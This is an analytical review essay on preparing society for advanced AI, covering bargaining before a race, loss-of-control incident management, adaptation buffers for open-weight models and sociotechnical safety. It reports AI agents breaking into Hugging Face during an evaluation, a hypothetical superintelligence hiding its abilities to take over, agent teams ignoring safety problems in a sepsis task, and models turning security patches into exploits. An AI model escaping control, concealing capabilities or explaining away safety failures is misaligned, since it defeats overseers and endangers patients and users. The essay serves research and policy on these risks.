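MacAskill and Moorhouse derive a programme of "AGI preparedness" from these conditions. Most of it would improve decisions in general, which helps even with challenges nobody has predicted. They want AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and an agreed sign that the period of very fast progress has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. They also want researchers to organise now and refuse to work for irresponsible companies, because researchers will lose most of their influence once AI automates their jobs.

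One of their proposals seems risky. They suggest that speeding up some AI progress now could make the later acceleration less abrupt, because fewer easy improvements would remain. But nobody knows at what point AI research will start to accelerate itself, so the attempt might instead bring the dangerous period forward.

### A bargain to make before the race ends

MacAskill and Moorhouse's most distinctive argument is that people will make some agreements only while they don't know who will win. This resembles the "veil of ignorance" in philosophy, behind which people choose fair rules because they don't know what position they will hold.

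Suppose two countries are racing to build superintelligence, and the winner will control all the world's resources. The weaker country has a 20% chance of winning. The two countries could instead agree that the weaker one will get 20% of the resources and the stronger one 80%, whoever wins.

Most people are risk-averse, meaning that each additional amount of wealth matters less to them than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to let the value of a share *x* be its square root, √*x*. For the weaker country, the two options are then worth:

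- a sure 20%: √0.2 ≈ 0.45
- a 20% chance of everything: 0.2 × √1 = 0.20

The stronger country also gains from the agreement, because a guaranteed 80% share is worth √0.8 ≈ 0.89 to it, while an 80% chance of everything is worth 0.80.

Any agreement that gives the weaker country between 4% and 36% makes both countries better off, so they need not choose exactly these shares. The weaker one should accept anything above 4%, because √0.04 = 0.20, and the stronger one should accept anything above 64%, because √0.64 = 0.80.

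After the race, keeping everything is worth 1 to the winner and keeping 80% is worth 0.89, so the winner has no selfish reason to share. The opportunity for a deal also shrinks before the race ends. If the weaker country's chance of winning falls from 20% to 1%, its rival will demand at least 98% (0.99² ≈ 0.98), leaving the weaker country 2% at most.

The result depends on both countries being risk-averse. A government that valued resources in proportion to their amount would value the two options equally, and one that cared only about total victory would refuse to share.

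The bigger difficulty is that the winner might break its promise. Suppose the weaker country would keep its own word and thinks the stronger one would do so with probability *h*. The weaker country has a 20% chance of winning and an 80% chance of having to rely on its rival, so the agreement is worth 0.2 × 0.45 + 0.8 × *h* × 0.45. This exceeds 0.20 if *h* is above about 31%. By the same reasoning, the stronger country needs to think the chance of its rival keeping its word is above about 47%. Neither threshold is very high, but a country that had just gained control of the world might not be even that likely to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible is very hard, and hope that AI could help.

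The same reasoning applies within a country, where enforcement may be easier. Today nearly all Americans might agree that no small group should be able to take complete control of their government. Once it becomes clear who could gain that power from AI, those people will have a reason to oppose restrictions on taking it.

### Aligned, but not the end of the matter

The argument also treats alignment as something engineers either achieve or don't. Carlsmith, in *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, distinguishes weaker and stronger kinds of success. By his definition, people could solve the problem and still be unable to build more powerful AI safely, keep up with reckless competitors, or avoid losing control later. It would be a mistake to stop preparing after that kind of success.

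Even an obedient superintelligence would need instructions. Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that people would find it hard to instruct such an AI sensibly because it would be so much more intelligent than they are. A superintelligence might help them work out what to ask, but they would need a way to judge its suggestions.

Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the main danger comes from the power superintelligence would give people, and from how much easier it would make developing dangerous technologies. An aligned superintelligence could help people defend themselves, but if many people had one, some could use theirs to attack.

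Some supporters of rapid development go further and would let existing problems get worse in the meantime. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) examines the claim that people should accept more climate change in the short term to build a superintelligence that would then reverse it. The paper concludes that there is not enough reason to think an AI able to solve major human problems is close. AI has since solved long-open mathematical problems, which makes scepticism about its abilities harder to defend. But cutting emissions, unlike checking a proof by computer, requires the cooperation of governments, companies and voters.

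### Surviving a loss of control

When an AI escapes human control, preparation is pointless only if people cannot regain control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses Bengio and colleagues' definition of loss of control, which covers cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The first kind needs a plan for response and recovery. For the second, the paper proposes identifying the cases in advance and changing the conditions that make recovery impossible. For example, engineers could give every large power station a physical off switch that no computer attack can override.

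The response depends on whether the AI is resisting control. If AI systems are interacting too quickly for people to intervene, but none is trying to escape control, an automatic circuit breaker could stop them, much as stock exchanges already halt trading when prices fall very fast. If an AI is deliberately resisting, the authorities would need a series of increasingly severe measures, from isolating one system to shutting down networks or power. They would keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

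A long shutdown could cause a catastrophe by interrupting food, medicine and electricity. Gruetzemacher therefore treats ordinary emergency planning as a way to reduce the risk from AI. A government that can feed people and keep functioning without the internet is more likely to order a shutdown when it needs to. Being prepared might also deter an AI from trying to take over, since the attempt would be less likely to succeed. Researchers have studied how to feed people after a global disaster, but Gruetzemacher reports that no country has used their findings to become more resilient.

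MIRI's account suggests that all this would fail against a superintelligence. It would hide its abilities until it could win, and it could prepare several ways to take over, only one of which would have to work. MIRI compares the contest to a modern army fighting one from the 11th century. Gruetzemacher cites Yudkowsky and Soares for the assumption that such incidents are unmanageable, and he thinks this assumption explains why so few researchers have studied how to manage them.

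Both sides may be right about different AI systems. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 escaped their developers' control but came nowhere near a takeover, while an AI that far surpassed humans at everything might leave no chance to respond. Preparation matters most between these extremes, and nobody knows how many future systems will fall there. A Lawfare reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book notes that the book does not settle whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman AI. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists further gaps in the argument for catastrophe but allows that someone may be able to fill them.

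Gruetzemacher's plan has large gaps, several of which he acknowledges. It doesn't explain how to detect an incident and confirm that it is real, and it says little about how countries would cooperate. Some of its examples assume that computer systems that are secure now would stay secure against a superintelligence, which is optimistic given how many security holes new models have already found. Gruetzemacher also counts gradual disempowerment as an accidental loss of control, but a circuit breaker designed for a sudden crash would probably not react to a decline that took 20 years.

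### If nobody can solve alignment

A more pessimistic critic could say that the whole case for preparedness assumes a solution to alignment, since laws about space or digital minds would matter little if people were no longer in charge. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't show that alignment is possible. They accept that there is no widely agreed solution and that leading experts consider the risk of takeover substantial, but they leave that subject largely to others.

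*Don't Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) distinguishes unsolved problems that people can rationally expect to solve from those they cannot. Which kind of problem alignment is depends largely on whether experience with today's models will carry over to superintelligence. Engineers have reduced many known faults in current models, which gives some grounds for hope. MIRI counters that good behaviour in an AI that cannot take over is little evidence of what it would do if it could, just as the way someone plays a board game doesn't show whether they would abuse real power.

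A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how this judgment should affect the division of effort. Let the best possible future be worth 100 points, a takeover 0, and a future with aligned AI but an unprepared society 50. Suppose a budget could either reduce the chance of takeover by a tenth of its current level, or prepare society well enough to raise the value of the aligned future from 50 to 55.

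| Chance of takeover | Gain from alignment work | Gain from preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 2.5 points |
| 90% | 4.5 points | 0.5 points |

If the chance of takeover is 10%, for example, alignment work lowers it to 9%, which adds 0.5 points on average (1% of a future worth 50). Preparation adds 5 points in the 90% of cases without a takeover, or 4.5 on average.

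Pessimists should therefore put much more into alignment than optimists do, but preparation still has some value even at 90%. If preparation also prevented one takeover in twenty, as Gruetzemacher's measures might, its gain in the bottom row would rise from 0.5 to about 3 points. The first few projects of either kind will probably do more good than the hundredth, which is a reason to fund some of both.

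The table assumes that alignment work succeeds to the same degree however hard the problem is. Someone who thinks research will achieve nothing in time would set every number in the alignment column to zero. MIRI, which is close to this view, doubts that even a well-funded crash programme would find a solution and thinks the work could take several generations of researchers.

At that level of pessimism, the best use of effort is to stop anyone from building superintelligence. MIRI's top priority is an "off switch" for advanced AI development, which would require governments to track the necessary hardware, confine the work to monitored sites and decide who can order a shutdown. MIRI adds that these measures would also help with smaller accidents, such as AI systems getting stuck in a loop and slowing down the internet. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future* also proposes keeping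 superintelligence off limits, while building other kinds of AI and the institutions to manage them. Diplomats, inspectors and legislators would do most of this work, and they would have to start long before anyone solved alignment.

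## How much time society has to adapt

The faster AI changes society, the more people must settle before they release a system, and the less they can leave to trial and error. Suppose a country needs three years to notice a new kind of harm, choose a response and carry it out. If a technology takes 40 years to transform the economy, the country can repeat that cycle 13 times and correct its early mistakes, but if the transformation takes three years, it gets only one attempt.

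Slow change lets institutions learn from the harm AI systems cause after release. When change is fast, both tasks have to be done earlier, because engineers must find more of the faults before release and officials must prepare for harms nobody has seen.

### The case for decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society has decades to adapt to AI. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI with electricity and the internet. They count both as "normal" technologies even though both transformed society. Researchers first invent a method, then companies turn it into products, and then people reorganise their work around the products. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that only the first step has clearly been fast for AI.

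Electric power is one of the main precedents for slow adaptation to a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines, gave workers more autonomy, and changed how they hired and trained people. They could learn how to do this only by experimenting.

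Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. The software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help find cases the doctor has overlooked. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop for a related reason. DeepMind's AlphaZero program became superhuman at chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but it would be too dangerous to let a car learn from thousands of crashes.

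Narayanan and Kapoor also distrust headline figures about adoption. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Those numbers are too old to describe AI use now, but trying a tool is still very different from reorganising an office around it.

The argument that slow adoption gives society time to adapt is convincing for hospitals and factories, but much less reassuring about attackers, who don't have to validate a tool or satisfy a regulator. A hospital may take years to adopt AI for its own defence, while a criminal gang can start using the same model in an afternoon. Narayanan and Kapoor address misuse separately, relying on resilience rather than slow adoption. A follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, warns that governments must invest heavily in resilience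 or resort later to more burdensome and less effective measures.

They also expect the adoption process to filter out dangerous systems. If a robot stole paperclips because it was told to fetch them as quickly as possible, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. But this protects people only when somebody is deciding whether to adopt a system. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, when no customer was making that decision.

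### Bottlenecks and the missing quadrant

Nineteen months after the essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation called STABL in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think that how quickly people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology will.

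They place STABL on a two-by-two chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. The table shows three positions on the chart, with medicine as the example.

| Position | Takes AI's potential seriously? | Takes bottlenecks seriously? | View of medicine |
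|---|---|---|---|
| **Technological determinism** | Yes | No | Superintelligence will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. |
| **Defence of the status quo** | No | Yes | AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. |
| **STABL** | Yes | Yes | Trials are a bottleneck, so researchers and regulators should find out how to make them faster. |

The STABL position is useful because it treats bottlenecks as problems people can work on. For instance, computer simulations might replace part of a drug trial, or an agency might change how it reviews the results. The same approach suits defence. If a hospital takes a year to install a security fix, someone should find out why.

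Kapoor and colleagues want a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as one part and resilience becoming central. They call resilience the most neglected part today. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for protection that doesn't depend on aligning every model or keeping capable models from people who would misuse them. Funders have put a few million pounds and dollars into resilience grants, which is consistent with the claim that resilience is neglected.

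The chart is less fair to the people labelled determinists. Kapoor and colleagues say that many heads of AI companies hold this view, and cite the prediction that a century of progress will fit into the next few years. They link to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which predicts 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. The reasoning is that skilled researchers are scarce and take decades to train, but once AI can do their work, a company can run as many copies as its computers allow, and some of those copies can improve the AI itself.

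Amodei discusses bottlenecks, including clinical trials. He argues that trials are slow partly because many drugs barely work, which makes their benefits hard to detect, and he points out that regulators approved mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months. His disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues is therefore about how much the bottlenecks will ease.

Both views could be partly right. AI might produce new capabilities as fast as Amodei expects while hospitals, courts and ministries change as slowly as electrification spread. Slow institutions would then delay the benefits and the defences more than the attacks.

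### Evidence for each side

One testable prediction by Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Ben Wilson reports for the forecasting site Metaculus that ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots statistically tied. The professionals had led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but the trend is against it.

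Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to tests of this kind, because people often give to charity willingly. Their objection is reasonable, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since researchers can't ethically persuade people to seriously harm themselves.

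A better test is how quickly organisations adopt AI for consequential work, which Narayanan and Kapoor call a key metric. If hospitals and power companies handed important decisions to AI within a year or two, and the systems worked, that would be strong evidence against the normal-technology view.

For people who expect a century of progress in a few years, the most important evidence is whether AI can do AI research. Kapoor and colleagues take that possibility seriously and plan to test it regularly. They see a growing gap between tasks where success is easy to verify, such as the autumn's mathematical proofs, and open-ended tasks. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote.

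Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a similar result from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The group gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, with about as much context as a new employee would get. No model reliably met the group's standards. The best ones did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results. Such findings go out of date quickly, and by mid-November Epoch AI had already tested newer models on real work.

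### Adaptation buffers

A government can prepare for a particular danger without settling how fast AI in general will change the world. The policy researcher Helen Toner proposed the idea of an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). This is the time society has to prepare between a capability's first appearance in the most advanced models and its wide availability.

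The buffer is limited because matching any fixed level of AI performance gets cheaper every year, even as building the best model in the world gets more expensive. A government can keep track of the most powerful AI by watching the few companies with enormous data centres, but if it is worried about AI that could help a novice attack the power grid, it has to control a capability that more people can afford every month.

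Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Permanent restrictions on a fixed AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective. She therefore wants society to use the buffer for defence, such as by helping infrastructure operators rework their security, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment.

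In practice the buffer starts when people can clearly see a capability coming, which may be before any model has it. Developers can therefore lengthen the buffer by holding back a model or a discovery, which delays its end, and testers can lengthen it by forecasting better, which brings its start forward. Toner thought the buffer for one capability, helping novices make known pathogens, had already begun in 2025, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to having it.

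### The length of the buffer in late 2026

The release of a capable open-weight model reasonably marks the end of the buffer, because the developer can no longer enforce safeguards or withdraw the model. Some of these models are released with few safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a test by the non-profit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the tasks in offensive hacking or potentially dangerous biology.

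*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the general lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Claude Fable 5.1 reached Kimi's score 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, so defenders had that long to adapt. For adaptation, this figure is more useful than the 93 days from the same analysis, which include 29 days when anyone could already download Kimi. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would give anyone who knew about them some extra time.

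The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* finds that open models trail the best closed ones by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so public benchmarks may understate the lag.

In cybersecurity, about six months is a fair working figure for how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on Epoch AI's index, where the best open-weight model in October 2026, GLM-5.3, scored between closed models from March and April. Some of the scores rest on only a few tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI's later *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026)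 found that an open-weight model from November matched a closed one from June on three simulated networks, so the lag has roughly held.

Cost determines how many people can use a capability once they have access. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Over half a year, that is a fall of

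13^(6/12) = √13 ≈ 3.6-fold.

An attack that costs $1,000 in computing today would therefore cost about $280 in six months and $77 in a year.

Individual cases vary widely around that average. AISI compared pairs of models by their price on hacking tasks that both always solved. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, against $15.17 for a closed model released four months earlier. This 2.5-fold fall is close to the 2.4-fold fall expected at Epoch AI's rate. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for a closed model released five months earlier, a 45-fold fall. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower general estimate than Epoch AI's, of 5- to 10-fold a year.

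### What fits into six months

Some defensive work fits into this interval, but much of it takes far longer.

| Task | Time | Number of six-month buffers |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a critical Windows fix in English hospitals in 2017 | More than two months in many cases | Less than one, if done promptly |
| Gaining the experience AISI associates with a "practitioner" in cybersecurity | At least 3 years | 6 |
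| Taking the EU's AI Act from proposal in 2021 to enforcement against general-purpose models in 2026 | More than 5 years | More than 10 |
| Getting large productivity gains from electric power | Nearly 40 years | Nearly 80 |

The hospital example comes from WannaCry, an attack that spread through a security flaw in Windows. Microsoft had published a fix two months earlier, but many hospitals had not installed it or were using versions of Windows too old to receive it. Six months would have been long enough to install most of the updates, but replacing old equipment takes longer.

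Lawmaking doesn't have to be quite as slow as it was for the AI Act, which covers a whole technology in 27 countries. A ministry that already has emergency powers can act in days. Legislators could similarly pass a rule in advance that takes effect when a test detects a particular capability. Training can't wait for a test result, because a government that needs experienced security staff in 2029 has to start training them now.

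Noticing a danger and deciding how to respond also take time. Suppose testers need one month to confirm that a new model has a dangerous capability, and officials need two more to agree on a budget. Defenders then have only three of the six months left to prepare. If officials had agreed beforehand which test result would release the money, defenders would have five months, with no change to any model.

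Once the buffer has ended, defenders have to deal with each new security hole much faster. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users, and the code reveals where the hole is. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, note that Firefox has more than 200 million users. This was a controlled test, but if the attacks had been used on the public, installing every update immediately would not have protected users in time.

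The strain is already visible outside tests. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a rush of critical security holes that people called "Black October", and cites a report that emergency security teams were struggling to keep up. Lambert thinks this looks like the system working, as more people and money go into repairs. He may be right, but the same few teams would have little capacity left for a second emergency.

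Toner herself doesn't promise that buffers will be long enough. Several new threats might arrive at once, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no buffer. She is also less confident that adaptation will work against an AI that tries to take control. Such an AI could be dangerous in its developer's laboratory before anyone else had the same capability, so the months open-weight models take to catch up would give society no extra time.

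## The objection that safety cannot be divided this way

Dividing the work between AI engineers and everyone else assumes that somebody can judge an AI system safe without knowing where people will use it. Many safety engineers and social scientists reject that assumption and take a sociotechnical view, which treats a machine, its operators, their rules and their surroundings as one system, and safety as a property of the whole. If they are right, nobody can build a safe model first and prepare society for it separately, because the model's safety depends partly on that society.

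### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The view owes much to system safety, a branch of engineering. Nancy Leveson, its best-known exponent, says in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson* that American aerospace engineers created it in the 1950s for ballistic missiles. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* argues that, contrary to common belief, reliable parts do not necessarily make a safe system. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, and a system is safe if it causes no unacceptable losses. For example, a chemical plant can reliably make its product while poisoning the neighbourhood.

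Leveson's clearest example is the Mars Polar Lander, which crashed on Mars. Its legs produced stray signals as they unfolded during the descent, which was normal. The software treated the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software had both worked, so making either more reliable would not have helped. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

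People are components of a system too. Operators have sometimes prevented an accident by ignoring a procedure that was wrong for the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators contributed to an accident by following their training.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply this reasoning to AI. (AUC, or area under the curve, is a common score for how well a model tells two groups apart, such as sick and healthy patients.) In their view, good results on tests of alignment, bias or robustness are necessary for safety but cannot establish it, because they describe only one component of a system. They especially distrust human supervisors as a last line of defence, because people who are not actively in control stop paying attention. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a person pushing a bicycle after its software failed to recognise them, and prosecutors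 charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed for the failure of a whole system.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for the division of work. Suppose a payment agent gets 10 invoices in 1,000 wrong, and a clerk who checks them catches nine of the ten. One wrong payment goes out. The developer then improves the agent until it gets only 2 in 1,000 wrong. The clerk, who now hardly ever sees a mistake, checks less carefully and catches only 40% of them. The average number of wrong payments per 1,000 is now

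2 × 0.6 = 1.2.

Although the agent has become five times better, the office has become slightly worse. Neither the developer's tests nor an inspection of the office before the upgrade would reveal this.

### What a model cannot see

Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). As with the fraudster's letter, a model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. The malicious part is usually the web page or attachment that an email leads to, which the attacker doesn't have to show the model. Propaganda poses the same problem. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. A propagandist could add misleading context to a perfectly honest model's summaries of true news stories.

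They therefore want most defences against misuse placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. Red teams would mainly give early warning of what attackers can now do, since any model can be misused.

They allow a few exceptions, such as child sexual abuse material, which is harmful however it is used. They originally included sexual images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew that exception after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine who has consented. A developer can still make its model refuse all nude images, and they think this is often worthwhile because it burdens legitimate users much less than refusing all emails would. So the case for putting a safeguard in the model depends on how much refusing would burden legitimate users, as well as on what the model can determine.

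Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some measures belong in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This seems right, and Narayanan and Kapoor already concede much of it in the exceptions they allow.

Their argument is also weaker now than when they made it. A chatbot in 2024 typically saw one request at a time, but an agent that researches the victims, builds the false login page and sends the emails sees most of the crime. It therefore has much of the context that the chatbot lacked, and could refuse. Attackers can respond by dividing the job. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people combined individually safe models to carry out harmful tasks that neither model could do reliably alone.

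### Who decides what counts as safe

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned the sociotechnical view into a plan for testing. They proposed three layers of evaluation, each covering more of the AI system's surroundings than the last. The table applies the layers to false information.

| Layer | What testers would ask | Who is best placed to test it |
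|---|---|---|
| **Capability** | Does the model produce false statements? | The developer of the model |
| **Human interaction** | Do people who use the product believe them? | The company that builds the product |
| **Systemic impact** | Do people lose trust in shared sources of information? | Governments and other outside bodies |

A model could do badly at the first layer and still cause little harm if the product labels its output clearly and people check the news elsewhere. Most of the evaluations Weidinger and colleagues found up to October 2023 tested capability, and few tested either of the other layers.

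Every such test depends on someone's judgement of which harms matter. Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, raised this problem in a 2023 *Science* editorial, "AI safety on whose terms?" Lazar returned to it at a Stanford meeting that Valenzuela and Harding (2024) describe in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. He argued that "safety" is a goal people have to choose, and that choosing it well requires understanding incentives and power as much as technology.

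At the same meeting, Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew a similar conclusion from a mathematical result in technical safety research. If a system optimises only some of the things its owner cares about, then under fairly mild assumptions it will eventually make the owner arbitrarily badly off, because it sacrifices the things it does not measure to improve the ones it does. The same mathematics applies when the owner is replaced by a group of people who each care about something different. Anyone whose concern the designers left out ends up worse off than before, rather than just missing the benefits. For example, a payment agent rewarded only for its firm's cash balance might pay small suppliers later and later.

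The result assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another, and some of the audience doubted that this is true in real systems. For example, a supplier's bankruptcy also hurts the firm, so an agent that looks after the firm will protect the supplier to some extent.

Consulting more people may also change a model less than expected. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a model. The public's rules differed significantly from the company's. But when researchers trained one model on each set, the two performed equally well, and the one trained on the public's rules was only slightly less biased on a standard test. This was one experiment in one country on an early model, so it doesn't show how much the choice of rules matters for agents that act on people's behalf.

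### A sepsis alarm, a driverless car and a team of agents

Epic's sepsis tool, which did well in internal tests but badly in hospitals, seems to be a strong example for the sociotechnical side. The tool relied partly on doctors' antibiotic prescriptions, so its accuracy depended on the doctors.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tool of this kind flags 95% of the sepsis patients whom doctors are already treating and 15% of the rest. In a hospital where doctors have started treating 60 out of 100 sepsis patients, the tool finds 57 + 6 = 63 of them. In a slower hospital, where doctors have started treating only 20, it finds 19 + 12 = 31. Its score roughly halves with no change to the software, and it does worse in the hospital where doctors need more help. Even in the faster hospital, only six of the patients it flags are ones doctors weren't already treating.

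However, this is also a flaw in the model. An engineer could remove the information about antibiotics, or count only alarms that come before the doctor acts. Careful validation might have revealed the problem before any hospital bought the tool. The sociotechnical view is more useful once a hospital is using the tool, since even an accurate alarm won't help patients if it goes off so often that nurses ignore it.

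Waymo's driverless cars are a harder case. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Yet California barred the cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries in these incidents.

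The ban is compatible with the cars' good average safety record. Most miles are ordinary, so a car can be much safer than a human driver overall and still be dangerous in a rare situation like a closed freeway, where temporary signs and police officers replace the usual rules. California judged the cars by their setting, as the sociotechnical view recommends, and a week later they were still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

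But the work in this case can still be divided among different organisations, although each has to know what the others are doing. Waymo can train its cars to recognise a closure, and the state can decide where they may drive in the meantime. Road agencies could also send the locations of closures directly to the cars.

The best experimental evidence for the sociotechnical view comes from Srinivasan and colleagues, who compared single AI agents with teams. The single agent was a coder. The team had a manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. Both had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The goals were to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

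The researchers had made the goals impossible to meet together. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even a program that treated nobody else would cost

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

Staying within $1,000 meant treating at most 14 patients, so at least half of those with sepsis would die. The agents had to decide how many patients to let die to save money.

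Teams usually made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's programs caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's, by about 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

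Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the problem to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each wait for someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the finished program was safe. When they did notice a problem, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as somebody else's job. This failure is hard to train away because staying within an assigned task is often good behaviour in an agent.

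Peer review among the agents did not close the gap in the sepsis task, even when reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. A group chat helped somewhat with two models. Naming one coder as safety lead, with the power to change any file, worked on three models but unevenly on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1. Teams reliably matched a single agent only when they had both a safety lead and a written safety specification from the manager.

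Human organisations have a similar difficulty. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not sincere or the others saw it as a formality. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded, engineers repeatedly warned about launching in the cold but could not stop the launch. A critic needs the power to change the decision, as the safety lead had.

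This is further evidence that a team of safe agents can be unsafe. It gives less support to the claim that engineers and society cannot divide the work, because the remedy was a few changes to the team's instructions, which the developer could make without a hospital's help. Engineers have to test the team as a whole. Srinivasan and colleagues assumed that the single agent struck the right balance between lives and money. In a real hospital, someone with the authority to make that choice would have to decide whether it did.

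### Why the distinction is still useful

This disagreement is partly about definitions. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines an AI system as technical artefacts, human agents and institutions together. On that definition, training a clerk or changing banking law is work on the AI system, so there is no separate task of preparing society. Anyone can adopt this definition, but they would still have to work out who can do each task. A hospital that uses Epic's model, for example, hires its own nurses but relies on Epic to retrain the model.

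Supporters of the sociotechnical view divide the work in practice. Weidinger and colleagues say the boundaries between their layers are gradual, yet they assign each layer to different people. A blurred boundary is a problem mainly when each side assumes the other is handling the work that falls on it.

McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, suggest how work on upstream safety, which concerns a general model before anybody knows its use, could connect with work on downstream safety, which concerns a product in its setting. They recognize that the controls a product needs depend on its setting. A humanoid robot in a care home needs limits on its strength because it handles frail people, while in a factory the most important control for the same robot may be a way to switch off its autonomy before maintenance. They also know from experience that a part is hard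 to assess in isolation. For example, an electric motor for cars might drive one wheel or a whole axle, so the engineers have to consider every arrangement.

They nevertheless propose a safety case made of separate modules, so that evidence about the general model can support an argument about a particular product. Suppose upstream researchers find that a driving model performs worse on roads unlike those in its training data. The downstream team can then ask whether a car trained in France would misread German road signs, and whether one trained in the United States could cope with British roads. In the accounts office, the developer would tell the firm that the agent's error rate had fallen, and the firm would again measure how many mistakes its clerk catches.

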